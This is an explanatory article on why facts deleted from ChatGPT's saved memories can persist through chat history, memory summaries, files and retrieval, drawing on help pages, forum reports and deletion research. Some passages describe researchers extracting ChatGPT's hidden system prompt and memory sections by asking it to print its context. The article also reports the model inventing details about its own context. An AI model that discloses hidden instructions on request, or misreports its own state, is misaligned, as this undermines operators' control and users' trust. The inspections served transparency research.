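# Why facts deleted from an AI assistant's saved memories can persist through its chat history

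## What are saved memories and chat-history reference?

ChatGPT, an AI assistant made by OpenAI, can carry facts about a user from one conversation into the next. OpenAI calls this feature memory, and it has two main parts. Saved memories are short notes about the user, such as "The user lives in Seattle", which ChatGPT stores separately from conversations and which the user can view and delete. Chat-history reference is ChatGPT's use of past conversations, or of information drawn from them, in a new conversation. If a user once mentioned living in Seattle, that fact may be in both a saved memory and the old chat. Deleting the saved memory doesn't delete the chat, so ChatGPT may still be able to use the fact.

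### How a model uses facts from earlier chats

The program that writes ChatGPT's replies, called a language model, does not learn from a conversation as it happens. Developers train the model beforehand by adjusting billions of internal numbers using a very large body of text, and those numbers stay fixed while people chat with it. If a user writes on Monday that she is allergic to peanuts, the model can take the allergy into account on Tuesday only if other software has kept her words, or a note about them, and gives them to the model again.

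That software works through the context, which is the text the model receives when it writes a reply. The context includes the current conversation. In ChatGPT, it opens with a system prompt, a block of instructions from OpenAI that users do not normally see. The system prompt can also include remembered facts. *I really don’t like ChatGPT’s new memory dossier* (Willison, 2025), by Simon Willison, a software developer who writes about language models, describes prompting as almost entirely a matter of controlling the context. A fact the user typed a minute ago and a fact the software copied in from last year both reach the model as text, and it can use either.

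The software can add the same text about the user to the start of every new chat, or it can search the stored material for passages relevant to the latest message and add only those, which engineers call retrieval. A fact that depends on retrieval may appear only when the conversation is about a related subject, so its absence from one reply is weak evidence that it is no longer stored.

Training on user data is separate from both features. If a user leaves the setting "Improve the model for everyone" on, OpenAI may use their chats and remembered information to improve its models, according to its help page *Memory in ChatGPT*. That affects models OpenAI trains later, but it isn't how ChatGPT can bring up a person's allergy the next day.

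### The memory layers

A memory layer is any source from which the assistant can draw a fact about the user. The October 2026 version of the help page lists past chats, saved memories, custom instructions, files and connected apps as possible sources, depending on the user's plan and region. It also describes a memory summary, which the system writes from such sources and updates over time.

| Layer | What it holds | Where the text comes from |
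|---|---|---|
| Saved memories | Short notes about the user, one item each | The model writes them during a chat |
| Past chats | Whole conversations | The user and the assistant |
| Memory summary | A running description of the user | A background process writes it from chats and other sources |
| Custom instructions | Standing directions on what to know and how to reply | The user |
| Library files | Documents and images in the user's ChatGPT storage | The user uploads them or ChatGPT creates them |
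| Connected apps | Outside material, such as Gmail messages | The user's other accounts |

Information passes between these layers. The past chat usually contains the source message, in which the user first gave the fact. A saved memory or a summary is a derived copy, which the system wrote from the source message and which may word the fact differently. The assistant's reply in the old chat ("Since you live in Seattle, bring a raincoat") is also a derived copy.

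### Saved memories and the "bio" tool

OpenAI announced memory for ChatGPT on February 13, 2024, in *Memory and new controls for ChatGPT*. It was testing the feature with a small share of free users and subscribers to Plus, its $20-a-month plan. Users could tell ChatGPT to remember something or let it pick up details on its own. In one of the company's examples, a parent mentions that her toddler loves jellyfish, and ChatGPT later suggests a jellyfish in a party hat for a birthday card.

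The mechanism was simple enough that an outsider, Willison (2024), found it within a day by asking ChatGPT to print everything from the words "You are ChatGPT" onwards. The output included the description of a new tool, "bio". A tool is a function the model can call by writing a message in a set form. According to the description, the model could save information by addressing a message to "bio", and the information would then appear in a part of later prompts called the "model set context".

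When the user mentions a fact, the model writes a note and sends it to "bio". ChatGPT stores the note, and later conversations open with the list of notes already in the context. ChatGPT does not need the original message again. OpenAI wrote in the announcement that memories "aren’t linked to specific conversations", so a note can remain after the chat it came from is deleted. The chat can also remain after the note is deleted, but in 2024 that mattered less, because the assistant did not yet draw on old chats when it answered in new ones. Deleting the note was then nearly enough to keep ChatGPT from bringing up the fact in a new conversation.

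OpenAI opened the feature to Plus subscribers outside Europe and South Korea that spring, according to VentureBeat's *How to use ChatGPT's new memory feature, temporary chats and chat history*. That rollout probably explains why OpenAI now dates the launch to April 2024. Free, Team and Enterprise users got the feature on September 5, 2024.

ChatGPT appears to create most saved memories without being asked, although OpenAI's *How does "Reference saved memories" work?* defines them as details that the user has explicitly asked ChatGPT to remember. *The Algorithmic Self-Portrait* (Dash, Wu and colleagues, 2026) analysed 2,050 entries from 80 ChatGPT users. ChatGPT had created about 96% of them without an explicit request, according to Mint's *ChatGPT may know more about you than you can actually realise*, which reported the figures. The sample is small and consists of volunteers, so the exact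 share may not hold for users in general, but sampling alone is unlikely to explain so wide a gap. The study also traced about 84% of the entries directly to something the user had said. Most saved memories therefore began with a source message, which is still in the chat history unless the user has deleted that chat.

### Chat-history reference arrives in 2025

On April 10, 2025, OpenAI updated its original announcement to say that ChatGPT could now refer to all of a user's past conversations as well as the saved memories. The update described "chat history" as insights ChatGPT gathers from past chats to improve future ones. Plus and Pro subscribers received the feature first. On June 3, 2025, OpenAI began extending a lighter version to free accounts. This version drew on recent conversations and gave only short-term continuity.

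A saved memory stays until the user deletes it, whereas details from past chats can change as ChatGPT updates what is useful to remember. In OpenAI's example, if a user once said she liked Thai food, ChatGPT may take that into account when she asks about lunch. This can happen even if she never asked ChatGPT to remember it and no saved memory of it exists.

OpenAI said little at the time about how this worked, and two people tried to find out by getting ChatGPT to print its context. Johann Rehberger, a security researcher, published his results in Embrace The Red's *How ChatGPT Remembers You*. He worked mainly with o3, then one of OpenAI's models, and checked what he saw on two accounts. The saved memories appeared as a numbered list with a date on each line, under the heading "Model Set Context", just as the "bio" instructions of 2024 had promised. Below it came separate sections that no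 user had written or could open in the settings:

- "Assistant Response Preferences", with 15 notes on his main account about how he liked his answers, each with a confidence label.
- "Notable Past Conversation Topic Highlights", with eight paragraphs on subjects he had discussed, some reaching back to 2023.
- "Helpful User Insights", with 14 short facts, such as his name, his work and the city he lived in.
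- "Recent Conversation Content", with about 40 of his latest chats. Each entry had a time, a title of a few words and all the messages he had typed, but none of ChatGPT's replies.
- "User Interaction Metadata", with details of his device, subscription and habits of use.

Rehberger expected to find a search function but came to doubt that one existed. He asked ChatGPT three times about specific, one-off conversations from about a year earlier, and its answers showed no knowledge of them. He concluded that the system kept recent chats, built up a profile over time, and always included both in the context as text.

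His sample entries mention Seattle three times, in a saved memory ("The user lives in Seattle"), among the insights ("User is based in Seattle") and in a recent chat where the user asks about the weather there. The samples may be simplified, or come from different accounts. But if one account held all three, deleting the saved memory would leave the other two in place.

Willison ran a similar prompt in May 2025, which produced a long profile of himself. The profile gave his location as Half Moon Bay, California, and cited conversations between June and October 2024 about elections, restaurants and pelicans. Earlier, when he asked ChatGPT to put his dog in a pelican costume, it added a large "Half Moon Bay" sign that he had not requested. When he asked why, ChatGPT said he had mentioned the town before. On another occasion, he had to restart a test of whether a model could work out where a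 photograph was taken, because his earlier chats had revealed the location.

### How far to trust the inspections

Rehberger and Willison both inferred the design from a model's account of its own prompt, which can include invented details. Rehberger noticed that when ChatGPT printed the saved list, it sometimes copied in items from the lower sections. One printout reported "3 memory-wipe events", which had never happened; he thought the model had guessed at them from recent chats about memory. Willison's copy says he was active on two days in the last one day, so either the stored data were wrong or the model garbled them.

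The agreement between the two is also weaker than it looks. Willison had read Rehberger's post, and his prompt asked for four of the sections by name, so the model could have produced those headings anyway. The contents are better evidence, because each man recognised specific details of his own conversations, many of them months old, which a model could hardly have invented. OpenAI's later account is broadly consistent with this. OpenAI's *Dreaming* explained in 2026 that the April 2025 update had introduced the first version of "dreaming", a background process that goes through the chat history and writes memories from it. The existence of a profile drawn from chats is therefore well supported, but the exact sections and counts come from a few accounts in spring 2025.

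The design has since changed. In a release note dated May 5, 2026, which appears in Devicebase's *Memory sources and more personalized responses in ChatGPT* (2026), OpenAI announced that ChatGPT had become faster at searching past conversations for relevant context. Whatever role search played in 2025, ChatGPT now uses retrieval and may well be able to find an old one-off chat of the kind Rehberger asked about.

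### The memory summary of June 2026

The larger change was a new version of memory, which OpenAI's *ChatGPT release notes* date to June 4, 2026. Until then, the background process had supplemented the saved list, but the new system relies mainly on it. ChatGPT keeps track of the details it treats as most important, updates them automatically, and shows the user the result as a memory summary. The Decoder's *ChatGPT now saves narrative dossiers about you* described the summary as prose in categories such as work, hobbies and travel.

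OpenAI said a main reason for the change was that saved memories go out of date. A saved memory that the user is going to Singapore in July is wrong by August, and the background process can rewrite it to record that the user went to Singapore in July 2026. This complicates deletion, because a system that revises its notes from many conversations can also produce new derived copies of a fact long after the user last mentioned it.

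The rollout began with Plus and Pro subscribers in the United States and later reached other countries and plans, according to Kosmo's *Neue Memory-Funktion*, an article on an Austrian news site. Where OpenAI offers the choice, users can return to the older list, which it now calls "legacy saved memories". Some users want the older list back, including one who said in *Memory Summary should not replace Saved Memories*, a thread on OpenAI's community forum, that they had relied on the explicit list as a kind of configuration file and found the change disruptive.

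### What the user can read

For deletion, the most important difference between the two layers is that users can read every entry in the saved list. In 2024, Willison could browse these notes and remove the ones he did not want, which is partly why he disliked what came after.

Information drawn from chats had no such display in 2025, so Rehberger and Willison had to prompt the model to get it. Users can see more of it now. Besides the summary, ChatGPT may show "Sources" beneath a reply, listing the past chat, saved memory, file or email that contributed to it. OpenAI acknowledges that both views are partial. The summary is a "high-level view" that may omit details because they are less relevant, unsuitable for a summary or derived from sources that ChatGPT does not display individually, and Sources may not show every factor behind a response. Users can still read their old chats in full,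 but they cannot fully see which details the system has taken from them.

Someone who deletes "The user lives in Seattle" from the saved list can check the list to confirm that the line is gone. But the assistant may still be able to use that fact even if the memory summary doesn't mention Seattle.

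## What does each ChatGPT deletion control remove?

No ChatGPT control short of deleting the whole account removes a fact from every memory layer. According to OpenAI's memory help page, last updated around October 22, 2026, users have to delete both the saved memory and the chat where they first shared the fact. They also have to remove it from the memory summary, other chats (including archived ones), files in Library and connected apps if it appears there. As recently as June 2026, OpenAI's advice covered only the saved memory and the original chat.

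| Control | What it removes | What remains | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delete a saved memory | The note in the saved list | Mentions of the fact in past chats | Can take time to take effect; OpenAI may keep a log for up to 30 days |
| Delete a chat | The conversation, with any connected-app data kept in it | Saved memories made from it; files saved to Library | Disappears from view at once; permanent deletion within 30 days, with exceptions |
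| Archive a chat | Nothing | The whole chat, outside the sidebar | None |
| Correct the summary | The wording the user corrects | The chats, files and other sources behind it | No period given |
| "Don't mention this again" | Nothing | Every stored copy | No period given |
| "Delete and turn off memory" | The remembered information shown in the summary | Past chats | No period given |
| Turn off chat-history reference | Information remembered from past chats | The chats themselves and the saved memories | Within 30 days |
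| Delete a Library file | The saved file | Chats that used the file | Leaves the main view at once; permanent deletion within 30 days, with exceptions |
| Disconnect an app | ChatGPT's future access to the app | Chats that already used its content | No period given |

The exceptions to the 30-day deadline leave some copies that the user can't delete. According to OpenAI's *Chat and file retention in ChatGPT*, the company may keep a deleted chat longer to meet security or legal obligations. The deadline also doesn't apply to a chat that OpenAI has already de-identified and separated from the user's account.

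### Saved memories and the chats they came from

Deleting a saved memory leaves mentions of the fact in past conversations, including any in ChatGPT's own replies. In an example from OpenAI's *Memory FAQ*, a help page from December 2025, ChatGPT remembers that a user lives in San Francisco and mentions the city when the user asks about weekend plans. A saved memory can therefore add a fact to chats where the user never typed it, and someone trying to remove the fact later may not think to check those chats.

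ChatGPT may also keep referring to a deleted memory for a while. The FAQ said this could last a few days, but the current page gives no figure.

Deleting the chat has the opposite gap: a saved memory made from the chat stays in use.

For Plus and Pro subscribers, ChatGPT can move less important saved memories to the background. These memories appear in gray and are easy to mistake for deleted ones, but they remain in the list, and the user can prioritize them again.

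Neither the FAQ nor the October page explains whether version history keeps a memory after the user deletes it. OpenAI said in the FAQ that Plus and Pro users could open a history of their saved memories and restore an earlier version by date, and the October page still mentions version history as a control that some users have. To restore an earlier version, ChatGPT would normally need to have stored its entries, so the deleted text may well remain there for some time. Users who have this control can check the history after a deletion, but neither page describes a way to remove an entry that is still there.

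### Archiving or locking a chat

Archiving a chat only removes it from the sidebar. The chat stays in the account until the user deletes it, and the user can find it under Settings > Data controls, according to OpenAI's *How to Delete and Archive Chats in ChatGPT*.

In 2025, a user in the forum thread *ChatGPT Memory and Chat History Usage Practicalities* quoted OpenAI's rule that ChatGPT would keep information from past conversations "unless you delete (or archive) those chats". The FAQ still had that wording in December 2025, but the October 2026 page omits it and lists archived chats among the places to clear. OpenAI doesn't say outright that ChatGPT draws on archived chats for new replies, but anyone who archived a chat in 2025 to keep it out of memory can no longer count on that.

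Deleting an archived chat should work like deleting any other. In *Serious data-deletion bug in ChatGPT Web*, a user with a university account reported being unable to permanently delete one archived conversation in either the browser or the mobile app. This single report probably reflects a fault rather than how deletion normally works, but it is a good reason to check the archive after deleting a chat.

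Since October 20, 2026, some users have also been able to lock a chat behind a PIN, which hides it from the regular history and from search. ChatGPT does not use new messages in a locked chat to personalize other chats. Locking doesn't remove what ChatGPT had already remembered from the chat, and if the user permanently unlocks the chat, ChatGPT may use the whole conversation again.

### Controls on the memory summary

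Users can correct the summary by highlighting a passage or typing a change into a text box. OpenAI also tells users to "delete an item" from the summary, but the page describes no button for doing this, so the user probably has to type a request to remove the line. Removing it does not change the chats and files the system used to write it.

"Don't mention this again" is a form of suppression, which tells the assistant not to mention or use a fact but leaves the stored copies in place. OpenAI says only that the option "reduces future references to the information". Telling ChatGPT in a chat not to use a fact has the same limit. Users can also mark a source as not relevant, which OpenAI lists separately from deleting it.

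"Delete and turn off memory", which OpenAI announced on June 12, 2026, switches memory off and deletes all the remembered information shown in the summary, so it is poorly suited to removing a single fact. Past chats remain, and ChatGPT may create new remembered information from them if the user turns memory back on. To keep the fact from returning, the user would have to delete the relevant chats first.

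It is also unclear how much this control deletes. OpenAI mentions only the information "shown in the summary" and doesn't say whether the control also deletes details the summary omits or entries in an older saved list. Even with memory off, ChatGPT may use limited context for safety in rare, high-risk situations.

### Switches, files and connected apps

Turning off chat-history reference stops ChatGPT from using past chats and schedules the information already drawn from them for deletion within 30 days. The original chats and the saved memories remain.

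Turning off the neighbouring switch, "Reference saved memories", doesn't delete any saved memories, but it also turns off chat-history reference. A user who turns it off to get rid of saved memories would therefore keep them in storage and lose the information drawn from chats.

Files are easy to overlook because ChatGPT automatically saves documents uploaded in a chat to Library as well. Deleting the chat leaves the Library copy in place, according to OpenAI's *Using Library to manage files in ChatGPT*. In June 2026, OpenAI's *How do I delete files I upload?* listed deleting the chat as a way to delete an uploaded file, but the newer pages are the better guide for accounts with Library.

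A deleted Library file may first go to a "Recently deleted" folder, where the user can restore it or delete it permanently. In Enterprise workspaces, backups may keep the file for up to 30 more days. OpenAI says that any text ChatGPT has already pulled from the file into a conversation stays accessible for as long as the conversation exists. Removing the file completely may therefore require deleting the chat too.

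Disconnecting an app has a similar limit. If ChatGPT quoted an email in a chat, the quotation remains after the user disconnects Gmail, until the user deletes the chat. The email itself also stays in the Gmail account. Google Drive files can appear in Library too, but the user can delete them only in Google Drive.

### A job search in six places

Suppose Dana tells ChatGPT in March that she wants to leave her firm. She uploads a cover letter for a job at another firm and asks for help with it. ChatGPT saves the note "The user is looking for a new job" and stores the letter in Library. In May, she practises interview questions in a second chat. In a third, which she later archives, she asks how much notice she has to give. When the memory summary becomes available in her account that summer, it includes a line about her job search.

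In September, Dana decides to stay. She often shares her screen with colleagues, so she doesn't want ChatGPT to bring up the subject. The table shows what each control, used alone, would do to the six copies. "Unclear" means that the answer isn't clear from OpenAI's pages.

| What Dana does | March and May chats | Archived chat | Saved memory | Summary line | Cover letter in Library |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
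| Deletes the saved memory | Both stay | Stays | Goes | Unclear | Stays |
| Deletes the March chat | May chat stays | Stays | Stays | Unclear | Stays |
| Archives the March and May chats | Both stay | Stays | Stays | Stays | Stays |
| Corrects the summary | Both stay | Stays | Unclear | Changes | Stays |
| Selects "Don't mention this again" | Both stay | Stays | Stays | ChatGPT should refer to it less | Stays |
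| Selects "Delete and turn off memory" | Both stay | Stays | Unclear | Goes | Stays |
| Turns off chat-history reference, if she has the switch | Both stay | Stays | Stays | Should go within 30 days | Stays |
| Deletes the cover letter | Both stay | Stays | Stays | Unclear | Goes |
| Disconnects Gmail | Both stay | Stays | Stays | Stays | Stays |

No step in the table removes more than two of the six copies, even if the unclear cases count as removals. If Dana followed the advice from June, she would delete the saved memory and the March chat. The May chat, the archived chat and the cover letter would remain, and perhaps the summary line too.

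If she corrects the summary by typing "I'm no longer looking for a job", the new line may still reveal that she once looked for one. Asking ChatGPT to remove every mention of the job search is safer.

### Deleting the fact by hand

OpenAI lists the places to clear but doesn't prescribe an order. It makes sense to look for copies before deleting anything, since a source that ChatGPT shows under a reply can lead to a forgotten chat. The summary is best left until near the end, because the system could add the line again while its sources remain. For Dana, the full sequence would be:

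1. Search the chats, projects and files for terms such as "interview", "cover letter" and the other employer's name. Open the archive and any locked chats separately.
2. Ask ChatGPT what it remembers about her work, and open any sources shown under the answer. Add the new chat to the list for deletion, because it now mentions the job search too.
3. Delete the saved memory, along with any related notes, and check the version history if the account has one.
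4. Delete the March, May and archived chats, and any others that mention the search.
5. Delete the cover letter from Library, and then from "Recently deleted". Some accounts now have an area called Space in place of Library.
6. Remove any mention from custom instructions. OpenAI names these as a source for personalization but leaves them out of its list of places to clear.
7. Delete any related emails or documents in connected apps, or disconnect the apps.
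8. Take the line out of the memory summary.
9. Check again after a few days, and once more after 30 days.

The final checks can create new copies of the fact. If Dana asks "Am I looking for a job?" in a regular chat, the question becomes part of her history. A temporary chat avoids this because it doesn't create memories and stays out of the history unless the user saves it. Since August 27, 2026, users have been able to let a temporary chat use their existing memories, so Dana could ask there. OpenAI doesn't say whether such a chat draws on past conversations the way a regular chat does, so an answer that doesn't mention her job search would be encouraging but not conclusive.

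Finding every chat is the hardest part. OpenAI released a new search across chats, projects, images and documents in July 2026, but a search for "job" may miss a message in which Dana wrote that she was "thinking of moving on". She could also export her data and read through the text herself, but that takes time in a large account. The user who started *ChatGPT Memory and Chat History Usage Practicalities* gave up on sorting thousands of old chats and deleted the entire history. Within days, the user was again sorting through more than 30 short, abandoned chats a day.

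Dana can use ChatGPT's source list and summary to find a remaining copy, but both can be incomplete, so she can't use them to prove that no copies remain. According to a release note quoted in Tom's Guide's *ChatGPT’s improved memory makes it feel way more personal*, any past chat used to answer a question would appear as a source that the user could open. This can turn up a chat Dana has forgotten, but only if ChatGPT uses it to answer her question. Engadget's *ChatGPT's memory is getting better, especially if you're on the free tier* reported that users could edit or delete the information behind an answer as desired, but according to OpenAI, the available actions depend on the type of source.

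Dana also has to delete the entire chat to remove one fact, because OpenAI's instructions don't include a way to delete a single message. Users can edit earlier messages, but OpenAI doesn't explain in the release notes that mention editing whether this deletes the original wording. If Dana's interview practice includes accounting notes she wants to keep, she has to copy them elsewhere first, because OpenAI cannot restore a deleted chat.

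If she deletes the whole account, she avoids the search but loses everything else in the account. OpenAI's *Deleting your ChatGPT account* says the company will delete the user's data within 30 days, except for a limited set of data that the law requires or permits it to keep longer.

### How the switches changed in 2026

At the start of 2026, users could turn chat-history reference off while keeping saved memories on. Deleting a saved memory then had almost the same effect as in 2024, before chat-history reference existed. Users could also use the switch to delete what ChatGPT had gathered from their chats without changing their saved memories.

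The new memory system of June 2026 changed the settings, and some users who went back to the older list of saved memories found that the separate switch for referencing chat history was gone. In *Restore “Reference Chat History” Toggle When Using Saved Memories*, a forum thread from the summer of 2026, one user could see only "Enable memory" and a link for managing saved memories. Several others reported the same problem and said that unrelated chats were affecting new conversations.

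One of these users contacted OpenAI support, which first replied that the option was still available. The user sent screenshots from the Android, desktop and web apps. By the user's account, support then accepted that there appeared to be an issue, repeated that the switch should be there, and suggested troubleshooting steps. The user believed that OpenAI had removed the switch deliberately. The thread doesn't show whether that is true, since it contains only users' reports of what support told them. Neither does the October help page, which describes the switch only for users whose settings include it.

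Users tried to work around the missing switch. One suggested telling ChatGPT, in both saved memories and custom instructions, to treat every conversation as separate. Another replied that such instructions had not stopped ChatGPT from inserting theories and settings from an unrelated chat. That user had instead moved chats into projects with project-only memory, which stops chats inside and outside a project from drawing on each other. But another person in the thread pointed out that project-only memory also excludes saved memories, which these users wanted to keep.

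The memory summary also made it harder to delete one item at a time. A user in the thread *Memory Summary should not replace Saved Memories* wrote that they could find a wrong or outdated entry in the old list and fix or delete it. With the summary, they said, it was less clear what information ChatGPT had and what it was inferring. A reply signed "Mark G.", apparently from OpenAI's forum staff, said the summary was not intended to replace saved memories. Another user worried that the label "legacy" meant OpenAI would eventually retire the older list.

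Without the switch, Dana would have to isolate her old job-search chats in a project or delete them one by one if she wanted ChatGPT to stop using them but keep her other saved memories. Turning memory off altogether would stop ChatGPT from using those memories too.

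## How can a fact return after its saved memory is deleted?

A deleted fact returns when ChatGPT reads another copy of it, or when the memory software writes a new copy from a remaining one. Company help pages document some of these routes, and researchers have demonstrated others in experiments. A few others are possible given how the systems are designed, but the evidence for them is indirect.

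### The original chat

A deleted fact can return most directly through the old conversation, which still contains it. Suppose a user deletes the saved memory "The user lives in Seattle" and asks a week later where to eat. ChatGPT may look up the chat where she mentioned the city, which adds her original message to the context in place of the deleted memory.

ChatGPT can still draw on a fact from the chat history after its saved memory is deleted, as OpenAI explains on its memory help page. Olga Ohrimenko, a computer scientist at the University of Melbourne, showed the same behavior in Microsoft Copilot in *Eternal Sunshine of the Spotless Mind* (2026). Copilot referred to a fact that was no longer in its saved memories but was still in the chat history.

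OpenAI says ChatGPT looks for relevant context only when this is likely to improve the answer, so the fact may not return every time. The fact can also return in a web search query. With memory on, ChatGPT may use remembered details such as a location or a diet to write the query, so she could get Seattle restaurants without having named the city in that chat.

### The memory summary

A fact can remain in the memory summary after the saved memory is deleted, which is why OpenAI tells users to clear both. *AfterDeleteBench* (Saleh, Nahavandi and colleagues, 2026) showed that the summary alone can be enough for a model to reproduce the fact. The researchers planted a secret in the memory of a small open model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, and their software built a summary from the stored records. They then deleted the record that contained the secret, left the summary unchanged, and asked the model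 for the secret once. The model produced the secret in about two thirds of cases, but never in matched runs where it had not been in memory. However, the summary in this test copied the records word for word, and a real summary may leave the fact out.

Removing the line from the summary may not be enough either, because the background process that writes the summary can find the fact again in the chat history.

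Microsoft Copilot users delete saved memories in one place and manage what the assistant remembers from past chats in another, according to Microsoft's *Manage Copilot Memory in Microsoft Copilot*. If they turn the chat-history setting back on within 30 days of deleting the remembered information, Copilot "adds back the deleted memories from your chat history", according to *How Microsoft Copilot Chat history works*. OpenAI documents something similar for users who turn memory off and on again. It doesn't say whether a single deleted line can reappear while memory stays on. This seems likely as long as the source chat exists, because OpenAI says the system updates the summary continually.

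A summary might pass the fact on after the source chat is gone. *Forget the Lineage* (2026) describes how this happens in mem0, software that developers use to add memory to AI agents. When new messages arrive, mem0 retrieves related memories and gives them to a model as context for writing new ones. A detail can therefore pass from one memory to the next without the model rereading the original message. ChatGPT might do the same, but OpenAI's help page doesn't say whether the background process reads the previous summary when it writes a new one.

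### Replies and later chats

ChatGPT's replies are also part of the chat history. If ChatGPT once answered "Since you live in Seattle, bring a raincoat", that reply can supply the fact even if the user's message is gone. OpenAI documents this indirectly by telling users to delete any chat where they "shared or referenced" the information.

*Forgetting Without Restarting* (2026) demonstrated the effect in agents, which are systems that use a language model to carry out tasks in several steps. When only the stored record was deleted, the agents revealed the target information as often as they did with no deletion. The information remained in an earlier answer, a summary, the agent's plan and a cache of saved computations.

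A reply can reveal a fact without naming it, which can make the reply hard to find. Searching old chats for "Paris" won't turn up a reply that recommends a walk along the Seine, but a model can easily infer the city from it. And if ChatGPT mentions the fact in a new chat, the user will have to delete that chat too.

### The request to forget

A user who types "Forget that I live in Paris" restates the fact. In a regular chat, this message becomes part of the history like any other.

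*Can Agents Forget When Asked?* (Xie, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports this problem in a simple memory system that stores every message and retrieves the relevant ones. The system can't delete anything, so when a user asks it to forget something, it stores that request too. It also converts the request into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, which lets it find messages on similar subjects. A later question about where the user lives could therefore retrieve both the user's original statement about their home and the request to forget it.

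Some systems suppress a fact without deleting it. *MemLeak* (2026) included one that kept the full conversation in the context. When the user asked it to forget something, it only added an instruction saying that the user wanted it to forget specific information. The model then had to ignore a fact that was still in its context.

Weaker evidence suggests that asking a model to remove a fact can make the fact easier to recall. Ohrimenko gave two small OpenAI models 40 facts about two fictional authors, along with many facts about other authors, and then asked them to remove each of the 40. The models kept the whole conversation, including the requests. One model, gpt-5-nano, answered 89% of questions about the 40 facts correctly before the requests and 95% afterwards. She suggests that its accuracy rose because the requests repeated the facts closer to the questions. But the six-point rise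 amounts to only two or three facts, and the other model's accuracy fell from 75% to 70%.

It is well established that a chat keeps a user's request to forget a fact, but not that this makes ChatGPT more likely to mention the fact. Users can avoid the problem by deleting the saved memory in the settings instead of typing a request. If they have already typed one, they can delete that chat too.

### Saving the fact again

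ChatGPT could also find the fact in an old chat and save it as a new memory. This is plausible because ChatGPT created nearly all of the saved memories in the study by Dash and colleagues without being explicitly asked. However, no case has been documented for ChatGPT's saved memories. The closest is Copilot's restoration of deleted memories, but those come from its chat-history feature rather than its list of saved memories.

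Saleh and colleagues took cases in which the model had already recovered the secret from the leftover summary and continued each one in two versions. The test software saved the recovered secret to memory in one version but not in the other. The researchers then asked for the secret in a new session. Qwen gave it in 64 of 76 cases without the new copy and in all 76 with it. A second set of secrets, written from unfamiliar templates, showed a similar rise, from 58 to 69 of 75.

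Two other models showed no such clear effect. Saving the secret made little difference for Mistral, and Phi-3 did slightly worse with the extra copy. The second copy may have added little, since the leftover summary was available in both versions. The experiment also doesn't show that an assistant would save the fact on its own, because the test software did the saving. The new copy could matter more later if the user deletes the old chat and corrects the summary, since the saved memory would remain.

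Two rarer routes are possible as well:

- **Restoring an older list.** A user with version history could bring the note back by returning to an earlier version of their saved memories. Other software also keeps such records: mem0 2.2.1 copies the text of a deleted memory into its history table, according to *Forget the Lineage*.
- **The model's training.** *Agentic Unlearning* (2026) uses the term "backflow" for cases where a model reproduces deleted information from what it learned in training, after which the system may store it again. This could affect a public fact, such as a politician's birthplace. It wouldn't normally affect something a user has mentioned only in private chats, unless the developer later trained a model on them.

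### How one message taints another

In most of these routes, the fact spreads because a model writes new text with an older copy of the fact in its context. Ohrimenko based a formal definition of deletion on this observation. She numbers the messages in a conversation, using odd numbers for the user's messages and even numbers for the assistant's replies. A reply's context is the set of messages the model received when writing it, including the user message it was answering.

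A message m *taints* a reply if m was in the context when the assistant wrote that reply. m also taints any later reply written with a reply it tainted in the context, so the taint can pass through any number of replies.

Ohrimenko calls m together with everything it tainted the dependence set of m, written Dep(m). It has a recursive definition:

Dep(m) = {m} ∪ Dep(r), for every reply r that had m in its context

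To find the set, one starts with m and adds each reply that had m in its context, then each reply that had one of those replies in its context, and so on until there are no new replies to add.

Deletion must then remove everything in Dep(m) from the history and keep everything else. Without the second condition, a system could pass by erasing the entire history. Ohrimenko does not require physical erasure; software could instead mark the messages as unavailable so that they never enter a context again. This is stronger than suppression because the model no longer receives the text, but it is not complete deletion because the copies still exist.

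### The Paris conversation

Ohrimenko's main example has eight messages. In message 1 the user writes "I live in Paris", and in message 2 the assistant confirms it. Replies 4 and 8 don't state the fact, but they contain enough information to work out where the user lives. In this version, the software selects a few relevant messages for each context rather than including the whole conversation:

| Reply | Messages in its context | Tainted by message 1? |
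|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | Yes |
| 4 | 1 and 3 | Yes |
| 6 | 5 | No |
| 8 | 1 and 7 | Yes |

Message 1 was in the context of replies 2, 4 and 8. None of these replies was in the context of another, so the search ends and Dep(1) is {1, 2, 4, 8}. Deleting message 1 therefore also requires deleting replies 2, 4 and 8. Reply 6 and the user's messages 3, 5 and 7 can stay.

A search for messages that match the statement about Paris would have found only messages 1 and 2. The record of contexts also leads to replies 4 and 8, without anyone having to notice that their wording reveals the city.

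The set is this small because the software was selective about the context it gave each reply. If every reply had received the whole conversation up to that point, as is usual within a single chat, message 1 would have tainted reply 6 too, and all four replies would have to be removed.

### A fact that outlives its window

Ohrimenko tested whether an assistant forgets old messages when the model receives only the most recent ones. In a similar conversation, gpt-4.1-nano received the latest five messages each time. This arrangement is called a sliding window, because the oldest message drops out as a new one comes in.

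When the user sent message 7, the window contained only messages 3 to 7, so message 1, which stated the user's location, was no longer in it. Reply 8 still contained information about where the user lived because reply 4, which was in the window, repeated the location. The model had written reply 4 while message 1 was still in its context.

Ohrimenko again gives the dependence set as {1, 2, 4, 8}. By her definition it should also include reply 6, because a window of five messages ending at message 5 still contains message 1. Every reply in the conversation is then tainted, and so is every later reply, since each new window contains earlier replies. A fact can persist this way as long as the model keeps repeating it or alluding to it.

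*A Survey on Long-Term Memory Security in LLM Agents* (Lin, Hao and colleagues, 2026) describes a study that shows why the later links in such a chain matter. Agents wrote reusable instructions for themselves and used older instructions to write new ones. Some of the early instructions were harmful, and removing only those recovered little of the agents' lost performance. Removing everything descended from them as well recovered more, but not all of it. The study concerned faulty instructions rather than personal facts, but the harm spread in a comparable way.

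### Deleting too much

A message can be in the context without influencing the reply. Suppose a user says she lives in Paris and later, in the same chat, asks for 15% of 80. The answer, 12, is tainted under Ohrimenko's definition, even though it doesn't mention Paris and would have been the same without the earlier message.

The problem is bigger when the fact is in a saved memory. ChatGPT stored the note about Dana's job search in March, and inspections by Willison and Rehberger suggest that saved memories are present at the start of each new chat. If that applies to Dana's account, the note has tainted every reply ChatGPT has written in chats started since then, including her accounting notes and any recipes. Ohrimenko points out that summaries have the same problem, because a summary is tainted by every message it was made from and passes that taint to each reply that uses it.

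She accepts that the definition may seem strict, but there is a good argument for it. The software needs only a record of what was in each context, so neither the user nor another model has to judge whether a reply contains a trace of the fact. Such judgements are easy to get wrong. For example, a recommendation to buy a raincoat may look harmless to someone who has forgotten that it was based on Seattle.

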